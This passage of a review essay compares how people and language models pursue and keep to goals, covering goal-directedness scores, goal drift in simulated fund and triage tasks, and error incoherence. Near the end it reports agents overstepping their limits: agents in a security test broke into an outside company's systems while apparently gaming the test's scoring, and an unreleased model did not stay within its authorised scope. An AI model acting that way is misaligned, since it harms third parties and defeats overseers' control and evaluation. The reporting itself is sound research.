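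Giving up can also be the right decision. *Evidence for a Behaviourally Measurable Perseverance Trait in Humans* describes a test that mixed easy, hard and impossible anagrams without telling participants which were which. Participants had five minutes, earned a point for each solution and could skip any item, so someone who stayed on an impossible anagram showed persistence but used up time they could have spent earning points. Quitting is also ambiguous in the progress ratio tasks described earlier, because at some point the next reward isn't worth the work.

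Another method, devaluation, tests whether the goal controls the behaviour at all. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes how it works in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets away from the lever, together with an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If it presses less than before, it was pressing to get the pellets. If it presses as much as before, even though it would refuse a pellet, it is acting from habit. A goal-directed rat and a habitual one may work equally hard during training, so effort alone does not distinguish them.

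People are harder to test this way. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained people to press keys for snacks, then had them eat one of the snacks until they were full. People who had trained for three days kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted, but three later studies failed to repeat the result. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many people who seemed to act from habit still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and changed one outcome from a gain to a loss. Most of their 107 students adjusted, and apparent habits were more common among those who had misunderstood the change. An experimenter who misjudges what somebody wants can therefore misread their behaviour. The same could happen with a language model, which may have aims that its instructions don't mention.

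### A score that allows for ability

Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by fully using the abilities it has:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) ÷ (R_full − R_random)

GD stands for goal-directedness. R_actual is the model's average result, R_random is the average result of acting at random, and R_full is the result the model should get if it used its measured abilities fully. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would suggest that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

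Here is an example with invented heights and results. Three blocks are 9, 8 and 7 centimetres tall, and the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The possible towers are 17, 16 and 15 centimetres tall, so random choices average 16. Model A measures well enough that its towers would be expected to average 16.8, but they average 16.4. It gained 0.4 over random choice out of a possible 0.8, so its score is 0.5. Model B also averages 16.4, but it measures so badly that this is the best average expected of it. Its score is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, or 1. The two models build equally good towers, but only model A could do better with the measuring ability it has.

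Nobody can observe R_full directly, so Everitt and colleagues estimate it from smaller tasks. They first ask the model to find the height of one block and record its errors over many attempts. A simulation then takes the true block heights from a real tower-building run and adds a randomly chosen one of these errors to each. It stacks the two blocks that now seem tallest and calculates the tower's true height. The average over 10,000 rounds is the estimate of R_full.

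The score depends on the finished tower, so a model can be careless and still score well. In the experiment, each reading of a block's height has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of that height. With the invented blocks above, a model that measured each block once and stacked the two with the highest readings would build the best tower about four times in five, and its towers would average about 16.8 centimetres. Even if it could have reached 17 centimetres by measuring many times, it would score about 0.8.

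### What eight models did with the blocks

The experiment used four main tasks, with three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower from two of them | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
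| Plan and Execute | Choose the two towers and also build them | The same, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do all of this without being told the heights | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, the program replaced one action in five with a random one and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one in five of its replies. The models were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks.

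No model's average score reached 1 on Information Gathering or the Combined task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that chance could explain their shortfall. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build a tower than when it only had to find a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but took no more and built towers that were not the best possible.

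The models did better on tasks that required thought but no measuring, and several used their abilities fully on Cognitive Effort. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, which lowered their scores.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar on a test in which a tower of blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This consistency suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model, at least on tasks with blocks.

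Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on Information Gathering improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the towers fell well short of what the model's ability to measure allowed.

### Could something other than low effort explain the scores?

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model trained this way has to balance building a tall tower against finishing quickly, even though its instructions mention only the tower. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while pursuing food, and argue that the score still shows how strongly a model pursues the goal it was given. That is reasonable, but a low score may then reflect a compromise the developer chose.

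Splitting a task into parts may also change it. Reporting a block's height calls only for accuracy, but a model building a tower has to judge how much accuracy it needs, and it may need less. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and built the best possible tower. Fewer measurements are therefore evidence of low effort only if the tower is also worse, as it was for most of the models.

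Deciding when to stop is a separate ability, and none of the subtasks measures how well a model does this while building a tower. *DoGBench* (2026) suggests that poor stopping decisions could explain why some agents investigate too little, and cites a study in which trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 per cent of cases. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents also often kept searching after judging their results useless. When the researchers told one model that it could answer without evidence, it stopped earlier, but its decision to stop still didn't depend on what it had found. An agent that does too much work in one test and too little in another probably has a poor rule for stopping.

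Everitt and colleagues checked whether long conversations caused the low scores. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, and the results were generally better than when the models managed the whole task themselves. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores. But the researchers had also decided for the models that every block's height should be estimated separately, so either poor planning or low effort on the whole task could explain the improvement. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, treats it as an open question why models that are good at the parts of a task are often bad at the whole.

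The study also can't show that people would do better, because Everitt and colleagues report no human participants. A person stacking blocks for a small payment might also measure each block only once. The net-filling game that Molinaro and colleagues used allows a limited comparison with people. GPT-5 was as good as people at choosing the best animal after a switch, but it switched too rarely and filled fewer nets on average. So it used this ability less than people did, though the cause was too much persistence.

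### What newer models do when told to try harder

In 2025, Everitt and colleagues also tried some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, but the models often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them. No one seems to have published a replication of the measure on later reasoning models, so the evidence on newer systems comes from other kinds of experiment.

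Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, four kinds of writing task, such as essays and translations. Some prompts ended by stressing how important it was to do well. Three other language models compared the results without knowing which prompt had produced them. Excluding ties, they preferred the work from prompts that stressed this in 77 per cent of comparisons, and the improvement was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

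This suggests the models had been writing below their best, since the prompt didn't change their weights. The prompt may also have indicated what kind of writing the judges wanted. The stronger prompt produced longer texts with rarer words, and the judges tended to prefer both.

Zhou and Ackerman also tried to motivate the models with outcomes they seemed to prefer. They had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries, and used the choices to rank them. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund one of these outcomes if the model's entry won a competition. Entries written for a highly ranked outcome beat entries written for a low-ranked one only 51 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. Asking the models to make an effort improved their writing, but their stated preferences had no detectable effect on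 it.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o. Telling a model that its work was meaningless made its answers worse and shorter in every case, but promises of money and other encouragement had uneven effects. The models also tended to do better on tasks for which they had reported more motivation, with an average correlation of 0.33. Task difficulty, rather than effort, may explain some of that correlation, because the models reported little motivation for tasks they could not have finished, such as counting to a billion.

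Many current agents let the user set the amount of reasoning. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), higher settings led agents to check their work more, but this did not reliably improve the results. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both its lowest and highest settings, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 at the lowest to 12.3 at the highest. The extra checks were not needed to solve these tasks, since the model also solved them at the lowest setting. Because the same model may check its work less at a low setting, anyone reporting a measure of its goal-directedness would have to state which setting they used.

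Reports that agents seem lazy rarely separate effort from ability. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes an agent that stopped a training run of about 10 hours although it knew it had roughly 21 hours left. The paper calls this impatience, but the agent was looking for a faster method and may have misjudged its options. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored about 62 out of 100 for gathering the evidence a task required. The test has no equivalent of R_full, so it doesn't show whether the models could have gathered more.

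*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) comes closer to a devaluation test. The researchers replaced an agent's task and checked whether its actions changed to suit the new one. In many settings, as agents trained on example solutions, they persisted more in actions that no longer made sense. Agents could also keep acting on cues in their surroundings when they had no usable description of the task. Such an agent can look purposeful even though its goal has little effect on what it does, like the rat that keeps pressing for pellets it would refuse.

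### Looking for the goal inside the model

A model may also pursue the right goal but fail because it represents its surroundings incorrectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The share of its moves that were on a shortest route fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids, which were 7 squares wide, to 79 per cent on grids 15 squares wide.

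To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded the numbers inside the network just before it began to reason about a move. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from those numbers what each square contained. The probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. It recovered walls poorly but usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions, so the model seems to register roughly where they are.

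The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against this map. If the goal is directly above the agent but the decoded map places it one square to the right, a move to the right is wrong on the real grid but sensible on the map. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves were correct on its decoded map, ranging from 37 per cent in mazes to 88 per cent on grids with few walls. An observer who saw only the model's behaviour might have taken all these moves as evidence that it wasn't trying to reach the goal.

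The 58 per cent figure probably overstates how many mistakes the map explains. There are only four possible moves, and on an open grid two of them often lead towards the goal, so some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. On average, about 87 per cent of the model's moves also matched the real grid, compared with about 83 per cent for the decoded map. The probe therefore misses some of the information that guides the model.

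Arghal and colleagues also found traces of plans. A second probe predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before reasoning, the probe predicted the first five moves in the right order 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The model's internal numbers therefore contain some information about its next moves, but the evidence of longer plans is weak.

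Some mistakes seem to happen because something other than the goal attracts the model. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its few wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model was able to reach the goal, but this association sometimes led it away.

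A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use, so the decoded maps don't prove that the model uses them to choose its moves. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the model on a copy of the grid with the agent or the goal moved, then transferred the resulting internal numbers into a run on the original grid. Changing a single layer at the positions the probe had read didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, either where the network reads the grid or just before it outputs a move.

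## Do people and models keep to a goal over time?

People often fail to keep to goals they have set themselves. In studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, about half of those who intended to act did not. When put under pressure, four language models from 2024 drifted from goals researchers had assigned them, although the best kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Most models from 2025 withstood the same pressure, but many drifted when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. We can't tell from these results whether people or models keep to goals better, because the human studies mostly concern people's own resolutions in everyday life, while the model studies use assigned tasks in simulations.

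### How often people do what they intend

Across the studies of those three behaviours, Prestwich (2015) reports that a median of 47 per cent of people who intended to act failed to do so. Only 7 per cent of people with no intention to act did so. An intention therefore makes action much more likely, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular person will act. For physical activity alone, Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) give a failure rate of 46 per cent in *Beyond the cross‐section*. In *From Intention to Enactment*, more than a third of the Chinese students who intended to exercise regularly did not report doing so at the follow-up.

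Other reviews measure how closely the strength of people's intentions matches what they later do. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, cite an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that intentions account for, which is about 28 per cent here. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, a 2022 review, puts the share at 18 to 23 per cent. For exercise, Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, found a correlation of 0.41, which implies a share of about 17 per cent.

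Intentions can correlate with behaviour without causing it. Someone who lives next to a swimming pool, for example, may both intend to swim and find it easy to go. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) therefore reviewed 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured whether their behaviour changed. Intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated groups ranked above 75 per cent of people in the comparison groups on intention, but above only 64 per cent on behaviour.

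Part of the gap between intentions and behaviour may come from how researchers measure it. Jekauc and colleagues point out that a questionnaire may ask whether someone intends to exercise regularly over the next six months, while the follow-up counts minutes of exercise in a single week, so a person who had flu that week would appear not to have followed through. Intentions also change from day to day. In one study they review, about half of the variation in intentions to exercise came from changes within the same person over time, and in another, 71 per cent did. Someone who planned on Monday to swim on Friday but dropped the plan by Thursday abandoned a goal rather than failing to act on a current intention. A researcher who recorded only Monday's answer and Friday's behaviour couldn't tell which had happened.

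### Why plans fail, and what helps people persist

A plan can collapse because a person's preferences reverse as a reward comes near. Suppose a student values an evening out at 60 and a good exam mark at 100, but the mark arrives three days after the evening. Hyperbolic discounting, a common formula for how delay reduces value, is

V = A ÷ (1 + kD)

Here A is the value of the reward when it arrives, D is the delay in days, and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Ten days ahead, with k = 1, the evening is worth 60 ÷ 11, or 5.5, and the mark is worth 100 ÷ 14, or 7.1, so the student plans to stay in and study. When the evening comes, it is worth 60 and the mark only 25, so the student goes out. If rewards lost the same percentage of their value with each day of delay, the ranking would never change.

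Hunger and excitement can also make it harder for people to keep to a goal. Sheeran and Webb review evidence that people who set goals while calm or well fed don't allow for how they will feel when it is time to act. People also make excuses to indulge themselves when what they want conflicts with what they think they should do.

Some plans fail because people forget them. In an experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 per cent of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when their attention was elsewhere. People's surroundings can also bring a competing goal to mind without their noticing. For example, drivers who had encountered cues about moving fast were less likely to act on their intention to drive safely.

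The best sign that people will act on an intention is that it stays much the same each time a researcher asks about it. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* adds that strong intentions tend to be stable. Explaining persistence by stability is partly circular, because it amounts to saying that people who keep a goal in mind are more likely to keep to it. Evidence on practical aids is more informative. Keeping a diary of progress makes success more likely, but many people avoid checking their bank balance or what they eat, apparently because they might not like what they find.

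Another aid is the implementation intention, or if-then plan, such as "If it is Tuesday and I am leaving work, then I will go to the pool." The plan ties the action to a cue, so the person doesn't have to remember it unprompted or decide again. Once the action becomes a habit, the cue triggers it without any decision. Rhodes (2021), in *Multi-Process Action Control in Physical Activity*, describes lasting exercise as building up in layers, from reflection to self-regulation to automatic responses. The results of *From Intention to Enactment* fit this account, since the students who succeeded had firmer plans and stronger habits as well as stronger intentions. But a habit keeps the behaviour going even if the person no longer has the goal, which the tests of devalued snacks were meant to show.

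People also rely on external supports, such as calendars, deadlines, automatic payments and employers who notice when work is late. Social pressure has mixed effects. According to Sheeran and Webb, intentions based on people's own beliefs predict behaviour better than those based on what others expect. Announcing a goal can backfire when the goal concerns a person's identity. Someone who tells friends about plans to become a runner may already feel like one and see less need to run.

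An office worker who finishes a six-month project has usually had many of these supports. A model given only an instruction and a long context has few of them, so comparing the two would test the supports as well as the learner.

### A simulated fund manager under pressure

The most detailed early test of goal drift put models in charge of a fictional investment fund. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) gave the model a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing three months, the model received new prices and could trade. Some stocks were better for reducing emissions and others for making a profit, so each purchase showed which goal the model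 was pursuing.

The researchers then pressured the models with emails from investors complaining about the fund's direction and news articles praising its competitors. Once a model had begun to buy the wrong stocks, they also showed it articles praising the change. None of these messages contained a direct instruction to change its goal.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no pressure. If the model put 80 per cent of its available budget into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it did better under pressure, the score is zero, not negative. Chance alone can therefore produce a small positive average. For example, if half of the runs were 0.1 above the baseline and half were 0.1 below it, the average score would be 0.05 even with no real drift.

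Most of the scores were far too large for chance to explain. When the system prompt only stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimise emissions. Drift under pressure nearly disappeared when a stronger prompt told the model that this was its only goal, and that it should spend its whole budget on it and ignore the other goal.

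The more capable models did not always keep to the goal better. When simply told to maximise profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 for drift, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. That instruction may have left the models room for interpretation. A human fund manager who kept getting letters from worried investors might also give some weight to emissions, and few people would say the manager had forgotten the goal. Arike and colleagues noticed that messages were best at drawing models away from the goal when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, which developers encourage in post-training.

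Some behavior scored as drift may therefore be a reasonable response to new information. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no standard way to separate acceptable adaptation from drift.

### After a long detour

In a harder version, the model's lasting goal was to minimise emissions, but the system prompt told it to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. The model then had to notice that this stage was over, return to low-emission stocks and sell the others. The profit stage lasted up to 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

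All four models drifted more after longer first stages, even with the strongly worded goal, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases, and it lapsed only by keeping a few old stocks in the most difficult conditions. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying unsuitable new ones. Some of these failures may reflect limited ability, because a model had to look up the fund's value to learn that the first stage had ended.

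Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift, one of which was that the goal loses influence as more text separates it from the current decision. When they replaced the first stage with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone was not the main cause.

Another explanation was that models copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of random replies, and models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be affected most in this one too. They call this evidence suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copied the random text would receive the maximum score without having adopted the profit goal, so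 the score can't distinguish losing a goal from replacing it with another.

They also tested whether some models write records that better keep them on the goal. GPT-4o mini did somewhat better when it continued a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude made some unsuitable purchases when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. The two models still differed greatly, so the record explains only part of the drift.

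A model that copies an earlier pattern is like a person acting out of habit, in that the situation prompts both to repeat a familiar action after the reason for it has gone. The similarity is limited because a habit forms through lasting changes in the brain, while only the text in the model's context has changed.

### Newer models can inherit drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the fund-manager test with five newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran the last two both with and without extended reasoning, and included GPT-4o mini for comparison. Over 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal, only GPT-4o mini drifted more than trivially.

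The researchers then had the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. The instruction to maximise profit was still at the top of the context, but the record below it showed investments that served the other goal. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally continued the drift. Claude and Gemini with extended reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently.

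GPT-5.1 was the only model to recover consistently from a record with a 32-step detour. Most of the others invested new money correctly but didn't sell the old stocks, much like the models in the earlier study. The wording of the task may have been part of the problem, since GPT-5-mini recovered much better in another takeover test when the prompt stated that the available budget included stocks the fund already held.

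A model can also hold to a goal for too long. In one test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, without announcing the change in a new message. GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude with extended reasoning usually did too. Qwen3 and Claude without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old goal, following the record of their earlier steps instead of the current instruction. A person whose written instructions changed without notice might well do the same, so a fairer test would announce the change.

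Obedience to the system prompt doesn't predict well whether a model keeps to its goal over time either. Menon and colleagues gave models a user message that openly contradicted the goal in the system prompt. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it often inherited drift. Gemini usually followed the user, even though it had resisted the indirect pressure in the original test.

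Most models recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift far better in a simulated emergency room than they had in the fund, perhaps because sorting a queue of patients is simpler than managing investments. The models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. The score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the model made. With two insured and two uninsured patients, for example, there are four pairs to order, so one wrong pair gives a score of 0.25. But a model that moved a dying, uninsured patient to the front would count as drifting, so a low score is not obviously good.

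Values learned in training may affect which instructions a model drops. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that three coding agents were more likely to abandon instructions that conflicted with security or privacy than instructions that protected either. Violations tended to increase over time under pressure, so a check at the start of a task could miss them.

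### Does drift keep growing?

Longer tasks leave more room for drift, but drift doesn't have to grow without limit. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured it in conversations of about ten turns by comparing the next-token probabilities of two Llama models and a small Qwen model with those of GPT-4.1. The measure, D, is zero when a model's probabilities are identical to GPT-4.1's and rises as they diverge.

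Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the change in D from one turn to the next:

change in D = a + bD

If b is negative, D tends to fall when it is high and rise when it is low, and it settles at −a/b. If a is 10 and b is −0.5, D settles at 20. For the smaller Llama model, D settled at an estimated 20.4. When the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7, this level fell by about 14 per cent, to 17.6.

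This is encouraging evidence for reminders but weak evidence about long tasks. Random variation alone can make b negative, because an unusually high measurement is likely to be followed by a lower one. D also measures how much a model differs from GPT-4.1, so a model that writes in a different style has a high D from the first turn, whether or not it is pursuing the goal.

Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by Backlund and Petersson in which a model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Results varied greatly between models, and even capable models could fail catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens, about 200 times as long as the longest fund simulations.

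A business can fail even if its manager never lost sight of the goal. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, separates goal drift from the build-up of ordinary mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, even if its goal never changes. The survey also describes how compressing a long context to save space can silently remove something the agent needs. The software that compresses the context causes this loss, and keeping the original instruction in every context would be a direct remedy.

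### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

A model may also behave differently when it tries the same task again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error, so it lies between 0 and 1.

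Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and three invented models each try it four times.

| Model | Answers | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13, 13, 13, 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model A is consistently wrong. Model C comes much closer to the right answer, but its errors are entirely incoherent, because they cancel out on average.

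Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. In every setting, models were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had more incoherent errors than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain the whole pattern, but this doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a confused model may reason for longer. When Hägele and colleagues allowed models more reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

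Model size had a mixed effect on incoherence. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose as models grew, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. Bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, so larger networks had less total error, but that error was more incoherent.

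Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. If model B averaged four independent attempts each time, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has sent an email or sold a stock often can't go back and make more attempts to average.

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

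Critics objected that this technical measure of incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the everyday sense. A program that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, while an excellent system whose few small errors are random has an incoherence near 1. A skilled rock-paper-scissors player should vary its moves unpredictably, so a consistency test could wrongly count it as confused. Critics also argued that the paper's summary overemphasized the experiments in which larger models looked more incoherent.

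Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the measure describes what kind of errors remain, not how many there are. He accepted that a broken program counts as coherent if it always gives the same answer, and the team revised the blog post to clarify the definition. He still thinks the distinction matters for safety because, if a powerful model's errors are mostly variance, any goal it pursues without being trained to is less likely to stay the same across copies or over time.

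The experiments support the first part of that claim better than the second. If ten copies of a model each pursued a different wrong goal from start to finish, their errors would have high variance, but none would have drifted. Their errors would have little variance if all ten switched from the right goal to the same wrong one at the same point, even though every copy would have drifted badly. Researchers have to follow a model's behaviour within each attempt to find out how steady it is over time.

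Hägele and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about people. In an earlier survey by Sohl-Dickstein, one group ranked people, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether those being ranked kept to a goal.

### Long tasks and overstepped limits in 2026

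Recent agents can keep to a goal well enough to finish substantial work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

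The 16 hours measure a person's working time, not the model's running time. A success shows that the model stayed close enough to its goal to finish, but a failure may come from a lack of skill rather than from losing track of the goal. The estimate also doesn't show how the model would respond to pressure to change its goal, or whether it could keep working on a project for six months.

In other cases, agents persisted where they should have stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its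 authorised scope in internal tests. These cases are evidence that models are sometimes stable enough to pursue a goal for long. They can't show how often agents overstep their limits, since they drew public attention because something had gone wrong.

An agent can lose a goal, pursue it too far or pursue a substitute, and people can fail in the same ways.

| Failure | A person | A model |
|---|---|---|
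| Losing the goal | Forgets to take a daily medicine | Copies meaningless text from its own record |
| Pursuing it too far | Speeds through a town to reach a meeting on time | Goes beyond the systems it has permission to use |
| Pursuing a substitute | Enjoys being known as a runner and stops running | Keeps investing for profit after that stage has ended |

The categories can overlap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face went beyond their permitted scope and, if METR's interpretation is right, had also shifted their effort from the test itself to how it was scored.

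*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose a goal. The intention can be missing from the agent's later contexts, or it can still be there but the agent no longer connects it with the right object. An agent told to repair one file might forget about the repair, or remember it and repair the wrong file. Restating the goal would help with the first mistake, but the second calls for a clearer record of which file to repair.

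Reminders may not help an agent that pursues its goal too far, and could make the problem worse. The strongly worded prompt in the fund experiment worked by telling the model to care about one goal and ignore everything else. The same wording could encourage an agent with access to real systems to ignore limits that the prompt didn't mention.

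## Does the contrast show that language models are less intelligent?

The answer depends on how we define intelligence. If it means learning efficiently, the contrast counts against the way developers train language models, but less clearly against the trained models, which can learn quickly from their context. If it means succeeding at many kinds of task, the amount of training hardly matters. Neither of the two best-known formal definitions requires an agent to choose its own goals. People have also used the contrast to draw conclusions about understanding, when human-level AI will arrive and whether models are agents, but most of these conclusions need further evidence.

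### Two definitions that treat training differently

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up an agent's results in every environment that a computer program could generate:

Υ = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment. Simple environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The formula is a definition rather than a usable test, because no general method can find the shortest program. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments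 but rejects giving simple ones more weight.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Learning speed does affect an agent's score, since an agent that takes a long time to work out its surroundings misses rewards. But the score only counts rewards from when the agent enters the environment, so the time it spent learning beforehand doesn't lower its score.

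In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) counts that earlier learning against a system. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. He defines it this way because a developer with unlimited data can "buy" any level of skill for a system that generalises badly.

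In the earlier card game example, Ana needed 3 cards and Ben needed 10, only because Ana had played similar games. Legg and Hutter's approach rates Ana higher in that one game because she starts winning sooner. Chollet's approach rates them equally because they reason in the same way and her lead comes from earlier experience. A language model is like Ana if she had prepared for millions of games. Legg and Hutter would give it full credit for whatever it can now do, while Chollet would also consider how much preparation that took.

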